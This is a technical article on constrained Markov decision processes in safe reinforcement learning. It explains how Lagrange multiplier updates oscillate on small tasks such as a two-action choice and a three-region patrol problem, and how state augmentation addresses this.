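# Constrained Markov decision processes and Lagrange multiplier tuning in small safe-exploration tasks

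## Constrained decision problems and the Lagrange multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a task in which an agent makes a series of decisions to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, below a limit. For example, a delivery robot might earn reward for each parcel and incur cost for each collision. CMDPs are a standard way to express safety requirements in safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can learn by trial and error without doing harm. CMDPs are usually solved by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight called the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward, and adjusting that weight during training until the cost falls to the limit.

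Tuning the multiplier often goes wrong on tasks with only a handful of states. The multiplier oscillates instead of settling, the agent repeatedly breaks the limit while it learns, and the final policy may be far more cautious than the limit requires. These tasks can be solved exactly, some of them by hand, so they are useful for finding out why.

### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent is in some state s at each step and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a gridworld, a toy maze of squares, the states are the squares and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and randomised otherwise.

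The usual score for a policy is its expected discounted return:

R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything left to chance, including the starting state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

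Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build the constrained version by adding a second function, the cost c(s, a), which might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Cost adds up in the same way as reward:

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The designer also sets a cost limit d. The constrained problem is then:

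maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) states the problem in this form and introduces a method for training policies under constraints. A policy is feasible if its cost stays within the limit, and its slack is the limit minus its cost. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but every difficulty of interest here can arise with just one.

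Theoretical papers often state the constraint as a minimum on a safety reward instead of a maximum on a cost. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the agent a safety reward between 0 and 1 at each step and require its expected discounted total to be at least some number b. This is equivalent to a cost limit if cost is defined as 1 minus the safety reward. The largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), so "safety reward at least b" becomes "cost at most 1/(1 − γ) − b". One of their test tasks has 25 states, two of them landmines, with γ = 0.9 and b = 9.99. The safety reward is 0 on a landmine and 1 everywhere else. The maximum total is therefore 10 and the cost limit is 0.01, which leaves very little room for stepping on landmines.

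The limit applies to the average cost from the start of the task. Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a policy can satisfy this limit while behaving unacceptably after certain histories, because low early costs can offset high later ones and harmless runs can offset harmful ones. They propose a stricter model in which the expected remaining cost must stay within bounds after every history the agent might reach. The multiplier's failures appear even under the weaker, averaged requirement.

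### From queues to safe exploration

CMDPs came out of stochastic control and operations research, which study how to run systems such as networks and production lines. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The designer picks one objective to optimise and sets limits on the others. Altman's main worked example is a single-server queue in which the controller regulates both arrivals and service. The limit in this example sets how much delay is tolerable and doesn't concern safety.

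Safety researchers took up the model because an agent that learns by trial and error will at some point try something harmful. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it does on a real robot or a power grid. The difficulty is called the safe exploration problem. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for it and introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks that keep reward and cost separate.

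One alternative to a cost limit is a single reward that includes a penalty for danger. The designer must then choose the size of the penalty, with no way to check before training which size will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A limit can also be set directly at the saturation point that, according to Ray and colleagues, safety requirements usually have. Beyond that point, reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

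They also argue that constraints can keep the agent safe during training, whereas a fixed penalty does nothing to do so. This argument is weaker, at least for the CMDP itself, because the definition above specifies only a best policy and places no limits on the policies the agent uses while learning. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not by itself describe how to explore within the constraints; the algorithm has to determine that.

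### Occupancy measures and the linear program

When the state space is small and the transition probabilities are available, there is no need for learning. The trick is to stop thinking about what the policy does in each state and to think about how often each state-action pair comes up. The occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

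*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes this as a weighted long-run proportion of time. The factor (1 − γ) makes the numbers add up to 1 across all pairs. Return and cost then become plain weighted sums:

(1 − γ) R(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)  and  (1 − γ) C(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

Both are linear in x, but neither is linear in the action probabilities once the task lasts more than one step. A corridor of two squares, with no discounting, shows the difference. In the first square, "right" leads to the second square and "left" ends the task. In the second, "right" earns a reward of 1 and "left" earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns 1, and one that always goes left earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that tosses a coin in each square and earns ½ × ½ = ¼ on average. Averaging their visits gives a policy that tosses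 a coin in the first square but always goes right in the second, because only the always-right policy ever reaches the second square. This policy earns ½ on average, halfway between the rewards of the two original policies.

Not every table of numbers x(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits have to balance, since whatever flows into a state must flow out again through some action:

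Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)  for every state s

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P gives the transition probabilities, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations corresponds to some policy. Solving the CMDP therefore means maximising Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) subject to the balance equations and Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d. The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Lu and colleagues use a cliff-walking task with 21 states and 4 actions, which gives 84 unknowns, 21 balance equations and one cost condition. Dividing each x(s, a) in the solution by the total for its state gives the policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that any choice will do in states whose total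 is zero, because the agent never reaches them.

The linear program also shows why the best policy may have to randomise. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In a constrained MDP, the cost limit can fall between the costs of two deterministic policies, and the best feasible policy is then a mixture of them. Csaba Szepesvári gives a small example with two states, left and right, in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent on the left can stay, for no reward, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second, constraining reward. An agent on the right collects +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. The best policy then stays on the left with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5 on average. The best deterministic policy that meets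 the requirement never moves, and earns 0.25. If the agent starts on the left half the time or less, always moving right satisfies the requirement, so randomising is unnecessary. The optimal policy therefore depends on where the agent is likely to start, unlike in an ordinary MDP.

An optimal policy needs little randomisation. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with M constraints there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single cost limit and finitely many states, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Engineers sometimes require a deterministic policy, because a system that acts randomly is hard to account for. But as Szepesvári explains, even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently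 in general.

### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

A learning agent usually cannot write down the linear program, because it does not know the transition probabilities, and in large tasks the table x(s, a) would be far too big. The other classical approach avoids both problems. It moves the constraint into the objective, at a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

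This is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given λ, the term λd is a constant, and the rest, R(π) − λC(π), is the return of an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a). Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on this MDP without modification. A policy that is optimal for this penalised reward is a best response to λ. A λ that the designer chooses by hand and never changes is a fixed penalty weight.

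We choose λ to minimise the dual function g(λ), defined as the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the best return available within the limit. This is because the best feasible policy, π*, has cost at most d, so L(π*, λ) is at least the return of π*, and g(λ) is at least L(π*, λ). The λ that minimises g gives the tightest bound, and strong duality holds when that bound equals the best feasible return.

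Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for bounded rewards, provided that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit, C(π) < d. This condition is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. The textbook theorem does not cover this case because it requires a concave objective, and the corridor above shows that return is not concave in the action probabilities. They instead studied how the best achievable return changes with the limit. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy whose cost and return are the averages of theirs. The best return at the halfway limit is therefore at least the average of the best returns at the two ends, so the curve of best return against limit is concave. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it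 at d and never falls below it, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier, λ*.

The slope also means that λ* is roughly the extra return the agent could earn per unit of cost if the designer loosened the limit a little. Economists call this a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects λ* to shadow prices in resource allocation.

Strict feasibility also matters in practice because it keeps the optimal multiplier λ* finite. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the bound that if some policy earns return R₀ with slack ξ, then λ* is at most (R(π*) − R₀)/ξ. The less slack policies can achieve, the larger λ* may have to be. In a finite CMDP, linear-programming duality closes the duality gap whenever a feasible policy exists, so the bound on λ* is most of what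 strict feasibility adds in that case.

There remains the matter of finding λ* while the agent is still learning. The slope of g at λ is d minus the cost of the best response, so moving downhill on g means raising λ when cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is slack. Kushwaha and colleagues give the step in this form, to which one adds a floor at zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Without the floor at zero, a long period with cost below the limit could make λ negative, and the agent would then be rewarded for incurring cost. A primal-dual method applies this update while it improves the policy at the current λ. In practice, it usually changes λ before the policy has become a best response, and it has to estimate C(π) from the agent's recent experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* names one such method, PPO-Lagrangian,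 as the dominant choice. It combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm for training neural-network policies.

### The two-action task

Lu and colleagues open with a problem that has one state and one decision, and it illustrates nearly everything above. The agent chooses between a risky action, with reward 1 and safety reward 0, and a safe action, with reward 0 and safety reward 1. Its expected safety reward must be at least 0.7. In terms of cost, the risky action has cost 1, the safe action has cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. The task lasts a single step, so discounting has no effect.

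Let p be the probability of taking the risky action. The expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The limit keeps p at or below 0.3, so the optimum is p = 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.3. Neither deterministic policy is optimal, since always taking the risky action exceeds the limit by 0.7 and always taking the safe one earns nothing. Because the limit applies only to the average cost, the optimal policy still incurs a cost of 1, more than three times the limit, in three runs out of ten.

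The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3) = p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ

For a given λ this is a straight line in p, so its maximum lies at one end or the other. When λ is below 1, each unit of risk earns more than it costs, the best response is p = 1, and the Lagrangian equals 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 1 the best response is p = 0, and the Lagrangian equals 0.3λ. The dual function is the larger of the two:

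g(λ) = max(1 − 0.7λ, 0.3λ)

| λ | Best response | Cost of that policy | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always risky | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | always risky | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | any p | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | always safe | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | always safe | 0 | 0.60 |

The two lines cross where 1 − 0.7λ = 0.3λ, at λ = 1. There g reaches its minimum of 0.3, which equals the best feasible reward, as strong duality requires. This λ is also the correct shadow price, since raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the best feasible reward from 0.3 to 0.4, a gain of one unit of reward per unit of cost. It also meets the bound on the multiplier, which is (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1 because the always-safe policy has reward 0 and slack 0.3. If the limit were 0, no policy would have slack, the dual function would be max(1 − λ, 0), and every λ from 1 upwards would minimise it.

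In the row for λ = 1, the multiplier is correct, but it leaves the agent indifferent between all values of p and so does not single out p = 0.3. With η = 0.1, an always-risky policy raises λ by 0.07 per step and an always-safe policy lowers it by 0.03. Unless λ is exactly 1, one of these two policies is the only best response, so the update keeps changing λ. In practice, λ tends to oscillate around 1.

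A task this small is useful mainly because anyone can work out the right answer beforehand. Ray and colleagues had no known optimum to measure against in Safety Gym, where robots cross cluttered rooms whose layout changes every episode, so they scored each agent relative to one trained without constraints. When a constrained agent does badly there, the fault may lie with the neural network, too little exploration, noisy cost estimates or the multiplier, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. The two-action task has no network and nothing to explore, and its expected cost is p. If the policy still swings between 0 and 1, or settles at p = 0.1, the cause must be the update rule or its settings. Lu and colleagues' cliff-walking and landmine tasks are a little larger, but still small enough for the linear program to give the exact optimum, so we can measure how much return an algorithm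 gave up and how far it overshot the limit.

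## Why no fixed penalty weight picks out the right policy

In the two-action task, training the agent on an ordinary MDP with a fixed penalty weight cannot single out the optimal policy, p = 0.3, even if the designer knows the optimal multiplier λ* in advance. At λ* = 1, every policy ties. At λ = 0.99 the best policy always takes the risky action, and at λ = 1.01 it always takes the safe one, so a tiny error in the weight moves the policy from one extreme to the other.

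### Why the ties are unavoidable

No fixed penalty weight λ singles out the optimal policy of a CMDP when that policy has to randomise. Once λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and every ordinary MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. If no deterministic policy solves the CMDP, then at every λ at least one policy that is optimal for the penalised reward fails to solve the CMDP. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weights turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy".

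The optimal policy π* is among the best responses to λ*, because L(π*, λ*) lies between R(π*) and g(λ*), which are equal by strong duality. This equality also gives λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0, so π* uses the whole limit d whenever λ* is above 0.

Feinberg and Shwartz proved that, with a single cost limit, some optimal policy π* randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Always choosing one action or the other in that state gives two deterministic policies. Both must tie with π* as best responses to λ*, because if either action scored worse on the penalised reward, π* could improve by dropping it. The cost of π* lies between the costs of these two policies, so if randomising is necessary, one of them breaks the limit and the other leaves part of it unused. Every mixture of the two ties as well, so λ* has infinitely many best responses.

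Ding and colleagues work through a version of Szepesvári's left-right example in which later steps count, with a discount factor of 1/4. The agent starts on the left with probability 7/9. The second reward must total at least 0, so λ acts as a bonus on that reward instead of a penalty on cost. The only optimal policy stays on the left with probability 1/2 at each step and earns 8/9, or about 0.89. For any λ below 2, the best response is to always move right, which earns 1.33 but lowers the second total to −0.22. For any λ above 2, the best response is to never move, which meets the requirement but earns only 0.30. At λ = 2, all three policies tie.

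Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Alice and Bob each do best by choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If Bob does this, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't help her choose a move. But if Alice always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Bob has nothing to gain by switching only if Alice plays all three with equal probability.

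A CMDP can be treated as a game in which the agent chooses a policy to maximize the Lagrangian and an imaginary opponent chooses the penalty weight λ to minimize it. In the two-action task, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is 0.3 for every policy. If the agent picks p = 0.5, the Lagrangian is 0.5 − 0.2λ, and the opponent can make it as low as they like by raising λ. If the agent picks p = 0.1, it is 0.1 + 0.2λ, and the opponent can lower it to 0.1 by setting λ to 0. The Lagrangian stays at 0.3 for every λ only when p = 0.3. Fixing λ prevents the opponent from responding, and that response is the only thing that singles out p = 0.3 from the other policies.

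### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary patrol task with the same defect as the two-action task. An agent moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay put or return to R0. It must spend at least 1/3 of its time in R1 and at least 1/3 in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. All three shares are undiscounted long-run averages. In terms of costs, each step outside R1 adds 1 to one cost, each step outside R2 adds 1 to another, and each cost may average at most 2/3 per step.

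The two requirements take up two-thirds of the agent's time, which leaves at most one-third for R0. An agent that tosses a fair coin between its two available actions in every state reaches this limit, since it spends one-third of its time in each region. A deterministic policy cannot reach it in a single run because it always leaves R0 in the same direction, so in the long run at least one region gets no visits.

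Now give the two requirements fixed weights λ₁ and λ₂. Apart from a constant, the agent receives 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. Its best response depends on which of these is largest:

| Weights | Best response | Time in R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| λ₁ < λ₂ < 1 | alternate between R0 and R2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
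| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | stay in R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₂ > 1 and λ₂ > λ₁ | stay in R2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | any policy | any | any | any |

If the weights differ, the agent never visits the region with the lower weight. If they are equal and below 1, the agent is indifferent between the two regions but still spends half its time in R0, so the two regions together get 1/2 of its time when they need 2/3. If they are equal and above 1, the agent spends no time in R0. The only remaining case is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, where every policy is a best response, including the coin-tossing policy.

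### Why a zero duality gap does not help

Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, also called strong duality. They took this to establish a "fundamental equivalence" between the constrained problem and its dual, and therefore also between the constrained problem and maximising a weighted reward. The same four researchers considerably qualified that claim two years later in the monitoring paper.

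When the duality gap is zero, the dual problem gives the value of the best policy but may not identify a policy that achieves it. In the monitoring problem at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns a reward of 1, and subtracting the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 leaves 1/3. This equals the largest share of time the agent can spend in R0 while meeting both requirements, so the gap is zero. But an agent that stays in R1 forever, never visiting R0 or R2, also scores 1/3 on the penalised reward.

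A designer could try to break the tie by searching the best responses for one that meets the limits and makes full use of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that in general this search is as hard as the original problem. In the monitoring task the two problems are the same, because every policy is a best response.

### A primal-dual run on the monitoring problem

Changing the weight during training doesn't necessarily produce the right policy either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each, improving the policy by small gradient steps and adjusting the multipliers with a step size of 0.0025. The policy didn't converge to the coin toss. It kept switching between staying in R1 and leaving it, and met the requirements only when averaged over many rollouts.

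The switches also came late. Near rollout 382,000, λ₁ rose above 1, where leaving R1 is no longer worthwhile if λ₁ also exceeds λ₂. The policy didn't switch until near rollout 390,000, because the method took about 8,000 rollouts, or 80,000 steps, to relearn how to stay in R1. Meanwhile, λ₁ kept rising. The update adds at most 0.0025 × 1/3 per rollout, so the delay could have added up to 6.7 to λ₁, whose optimal value is 1.

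If the designer stops such a run at an arbitrary rollout, the current policy may therefore not be close to optimal. The designer could leave the primal-dual method running after deployment to preserve its good average behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues think this is difficult in practice, because the agent would have to continue estimating policy gradients while it works. Actor-critic methods, which learn a running estimate of future reward, would normally make that easier, but they depend on the policy converging.

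### Making the multiplier part of the state

One remedy is to learn the best responses during training and switch between them afterwards. The agent's policy takes the multiplier λ as an input alongside the state. Training samples many combinations of state and λ, and the agent receives the penalised reward for the sampled λ. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so any standard algorithm will do, and λ follows no update rule at this stage. If training succeeds, the agent has a best response for every λ in the range.

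The agent begins updating the multiplier when it is deployed. It starts with λ = 0, acts for a fixed number of steps, compares its cost with the limit, adjusts λ in the usual way, and continues with the best response to the new value. It repeats this cycle indefinitely. The method is called state augmentation because λ becomes part of the state.

The two-action task shows how this can produce optimal behaviour over time from policies that are not optimal individually. Suppose the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, with η = 0.1. It takes the risky action for the first 15 rounds, each of which adds 0.07 to λ, bringing it to 1.05. From then on it takes the risky action in three of every ten rounds, because three increases of 0.07 cancel seven decreases of 0.03. The agent follows either p = 1 or p = 0 in each round, but over time it takes the risky action at the optimal rate of 0.3.

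But it never makes up for the first 15 rounds, which cost 15 when the limit allowed 4.5. As long as λ stays above its floor of zero, λ/η equals the total excess cost so far, which is about 10 once λ is near 1. The average cost is therefore 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.31 after 1,000, and it approaches 0.3 only in the long run. Starting λ at 1 would avoid most of the excess, but the designer would need to know λ* first.

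Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a form of memory. In the monitoring problem, λ₁ tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its visits to R1, and the agent goes there when the shortfall is large enough. The floor at zero limits how much credit the agent can build up by staying longer than required. A policy that depends only on the current state has no such record, so it has to choose its actions at random.

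With probability one, the long-run average costs along the agent's actual sequence of states and actions satisfy all the limits. The expected long-run average reward is at least the optimum minus ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the cost of a single step can be from the limit. In the two-action task B is 0.7, so with η = 0.1 the expected average reward is at least 0.3 − 0.0245 = 0.2755. The proof assumes that some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit, that costs are bounded, and that the agent's recent experience gives an unbiased estimate of its current policy's average cost. A variant of the theorem replaces the last assumption with sufficiently long intervals between updates and a technical condition on the dual function.

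Neither guarantee provides a single optimal policy. If the designer freezes λ and keeps the corresponding policy, that policy is again a best response to a fixed weight. The guarantees also apply only to long-run averages, so they allow a long stretch of unsafe behaviour if a long enough safe stretch follows.

### Experiments with the augmented policy

On the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the augmented policy for 1,000 rollouts of ten steps, with a step size of 0.5. The probability of staying in R1 jumped between 0 and 1 without settling at the optimal 1/2. When λ₁ passed 1 at rollout 989, the policy switched in the same rollout, because the agent already had a best response for the new value. A ten-step rollout cannot spend exactly a third of its time in R1, but the average over all rollouts was 1/3.

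They conclude that the primal-dual method falls further short of the requirements between switches because its delay lets λ₁ grow larger. The delay is clear from the data, but the two runs don't allow a fair comparison of the shortfalls because their step sizes differ by a factor of 200. An increase of 1 in λ₁ corresponds to a shortfall of 20 steps in the augmented run and 4,000 steps in the primal-dual run, so the primal-dual method would have built up far larger shortfalls even if its policy had switched at once. Some of the difference in step size may be hard to avoid, since a policy that learns slowly may need multipliers that also change slowly.

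A larger experiment placed the agent in a 10-by-10 square with four regions, where it had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. After a million training iterations, the agent moved towards whichever region had the highest multiplier. It then ran 100 times for 200,000 steps each, with the multipliers updated at every step, and every run met all four requirements. This is good evidence that switching can satisfy several limits at once, but not that it can earn near-optimal reward, because the task had no main reward to maximise, and the requirements took up only half of the agent's time.

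Another way to use the best responses is to average them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average of all the policies followed during the updates recovers an optimal policy. This is difficult with neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour, and storing every past network is impractical. The average also has to be taken over visits, since averaging action probabilities state by state can give a different result, as the two-square corridor showed. A mixture policy averages over visits by picking one past policy at random and following it. In the monitoring problem, however, it might pick "stay in R1" and neglect R2 for the whole run. It would meet the requirements on average over many runs, whereas the switching agent meets them in the long run of almost every run.

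*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the idea to groups of up to 1,000 agents. In its main application, buildings control their own electricity use but share a limit on grid capacity. Each agent learns a policy that depends on its own state and on λ, and during operation neighbouring agents exchange their values of λ until the values roughly agree. With this exchange, the agents met demand and stayed within the capacity limit, at a cost within 0.2% of a centrally coordinated system. Without it, the same trained policies stayed within the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The method assumes that no agent's actions affect another's state, and it is meant for systems that can tolerate brief spikes above the limit, which many safety requirements forbid.

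### When a fixed weight is enough

The argument against fixed weights depends on ties among the best responses to λ*. If λ* has only one best response, that policy must be optimal, because the optimal policy is always among the best responses, and deterministic, because every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the policies then approach the optimum as λ is updated, and state augmentation is unnecessary, though it would still work. Szepesvári's one-step example has a single best response to λ* when the agent starts on the left less than half the time. In that case λ* is 0, and any fixed weight below 1 gives the right policy.

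In a finite task with one cost, the curve of best return against cost limit consists of straight segments that meet at corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A fixed weight can single out only these corner policies. If the limit falls between two corners, the best policy is a mixture of the two corner policies, and λ* is the slope of the segment between them. At that weight, both policies have the same penalized return. A designer who chooses a limit for safety reasons is unlikely to hit a corner by chance, so such a tie is the normal case whenever the limit affects the solution.

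How much this matters depends on how far apart the corners are. The two-action task has only two, at costs of 0 and 1, so even the best fixed weight that keeps the cost within the limit loses the entire reward. A task with many states can have many corners close together, so a fixed weight that yields a cost just below the limit may lose very little reward. Sweeps over many fixed weights can test whether this happens on robot tasks.

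Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, identify another exception, when the limit is close to the lowest or highest cost the agent can incur. Their argument is informal. If costs are never negative and the limit is 0, the update can never lower λ, so the penalty grows until it dominates the reward. If the limit equals the highest possible cost, the update can never raise λ, which eventually falls to 0 and leaves the agent to maximise reward alone. In both cases the problem is close to an ordinary MDP. For example, with a limit of 0.05 in the two-action task, a fixed weight of 2 gives the always-safe policy, which earns 0, while the optimal policy earns 0.05.

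With a limit of 0, the same weight gives the right policy. A large enough fixed weight does this for any outright ban, as long as the task is finite, costs are never negative and some policy incurs no cost. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight makes the best zero-cost policy score higher than every deterministic policy that incurs a cost, and therefore higher than every mixture that includes one.

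## Why the multiplier and the policy oscillate

A primal-dual method adjusts λ as the policy changes instead of using one fixed weight, but in the two-action task this keeps the policy from settling. While the agent's cost is above the limit, λ rises. Eventually the penalty outweighs the risky action's extra reward, and the agent starts choosing that action less often. Its cost stays above the limit for a while, so λ rises further than it needed to and pushes the agent into a policy much safer than the limit requires. With cost now below the limit, λ starts to fall, but the agent stays too cautious until λ is back below its optimal value. The risky action then becomes worthwhile again, cost rises above the limit, and the cycle repeats.

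The size of the swings depends on how the agent learns. Two cases are simple enough to work out exactly, one where the agent switches to the best response at once and one where it learns gradually.

### An agent that responds at once

If the agent adopts the best response after every update of λ, as the state-augmented agent did, each risky round raises λ by 0.7η and each safe round lowers it by 0.3η. In the long run, 30% of its training rounds are therefore fully risky and 70% are fully safe, whatever the step size η.

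For example, let η = 0.1 and start λ at 0.995. The agent plays one risky round and three safe ones, then one risky and two safe, twice, which returns λ to 0.995. The average cost over these ten rounds is 0.3, exactly the limit. But three of the ten policies exceed the limit by 0.7, and the other seven earn no reward. If training stops at a random round, the final policy has a 30% chance of being always-risky and a 70% chance of being always-safe.

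A smaller step size doesn't stop the policy from oscillating. In this example λ stays between 0.975 and 1.065. With η = 0.01 it would stay between about 0.997 and 1.007. A plot of λ would then look as if training had converged, even though the policy would still jump between p = 0 and p = 1.

### An agent that learns gradually

Most agents change their policy a little at a time. The log-odds of the risky action, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), are a convenient way to describe the policy. They are 0 when p = 0.5, large and positive when the agent almost always takes the risky action, and large and negative when it almost never does.

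An ordinary gradient step would change x in proportion to p(1 − p)(1 − λ), so learning would nearly stop whenever p was close to 0 or 1. The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, which removes the factor p(1 − p). The risky action's penalised reward exceeds the safe action's by 1 − λ, so the two updates become:

x′ = α(1 − λ)

λ′ = β(p − 0.3)

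Here α and β are the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. The prime means the rate of change, since we are treating training as continuous for now.

These equations show where the delay comes from. λ rises as long as p is above 0.3, so it peaks when the cost falls to the limit. The penalty is then strongest, and it pushes the cost below the limit. Likewise, x rises until λ reaches its correct value of 1, so the policy is riskiest at that point.

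Accounts differ on whether the multiplier λ or the policy lags. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the multiplier updates more slowly than the policy. In the monitoring problem, the policy took thousands of rollouts to react to λ. The equations contain both delays. For small oscillations, λ trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and the policy trails λ by another quarter.

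To see that the oscillation never dies out, consider the quantity

H = α(λ − 1)²/2 + β(ln(1 + eˣ) − 0.3x)

The slope of ln(1 + eˣ) is p, so the slope of the second bracket is p − 0.3. The rate of change of H is therefore

α(λ − 1) × β(p − 0.3) + β(p − 0.3) × α(1 − λ) = 0

H stays constant throughout training. Its first term is smallest at λ = 1 and its second at p = 0.3, and both grow without bound as λ and x move away from those values. The points with a given value of H therefore form a closed loop around the optimum. Like a frictionless pendulum, λ and x keep cycling around this loop and never converge to the optimum.

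The equations also give the length of a cycle when the swings are small. Near the optimum, p changes by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for each unit of x. Combining the two updates gives x″ ≈ −0.21αβ(x − x*), where x* = ln(3/7) is the optimal log-odds. This is the equation of a simple spring, with period 2π/√(0.21αβ). Large swings take longer because p must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how quickly λ can reverse direction.

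### Why real training steps make the swings larger

Training happens in discrete steps. If the method updates the policy and λ simultaneously, each from the other's current value, H no longer stays constant. The first term of H changes by

αβ(λ − 1)(p − 0.3) + αβ²(p − 0.3)²/2

The second term is a convex function of x, so its curve never falls below its tangent, and the term changes by at least αβ(p − 0.3)(1 − λ). This lower bound cancels the first part of the expression above, so H rises by at least αβ²(p − 0.3)²/2. If p is 0.3 but λ is not 1, H still rises, because the curve lies strictly above its tangent. Each step follows the tangent to the current loop and lands outside that loop, so the policy and the multiplier spiral outwards from the optimum, even if they start very close to it.

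The spiral stops growing when λ reaches its lower bound of zero. The multiplier stays there while the policy becomes risky again, so the next cycle starts from about the same place as the last. Updating λ from the new policy instead of the old one keeps small oscillations from growing but does not eliminate them.

### Two published runs

Lu and colleagues tested a natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) on this same two-action task for 1,000 iterations, with step sizes α = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 and β = 2/√1000 ≈ 0.063. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) analyses the method in detail. In discounted tasks, the natural gradient step can carry an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). Lu and colleagues' optimal policy, p = 0.3, matches their requirement of 0.7 only if γ = 0, so the factor here is 1 and the equations above apply directly.

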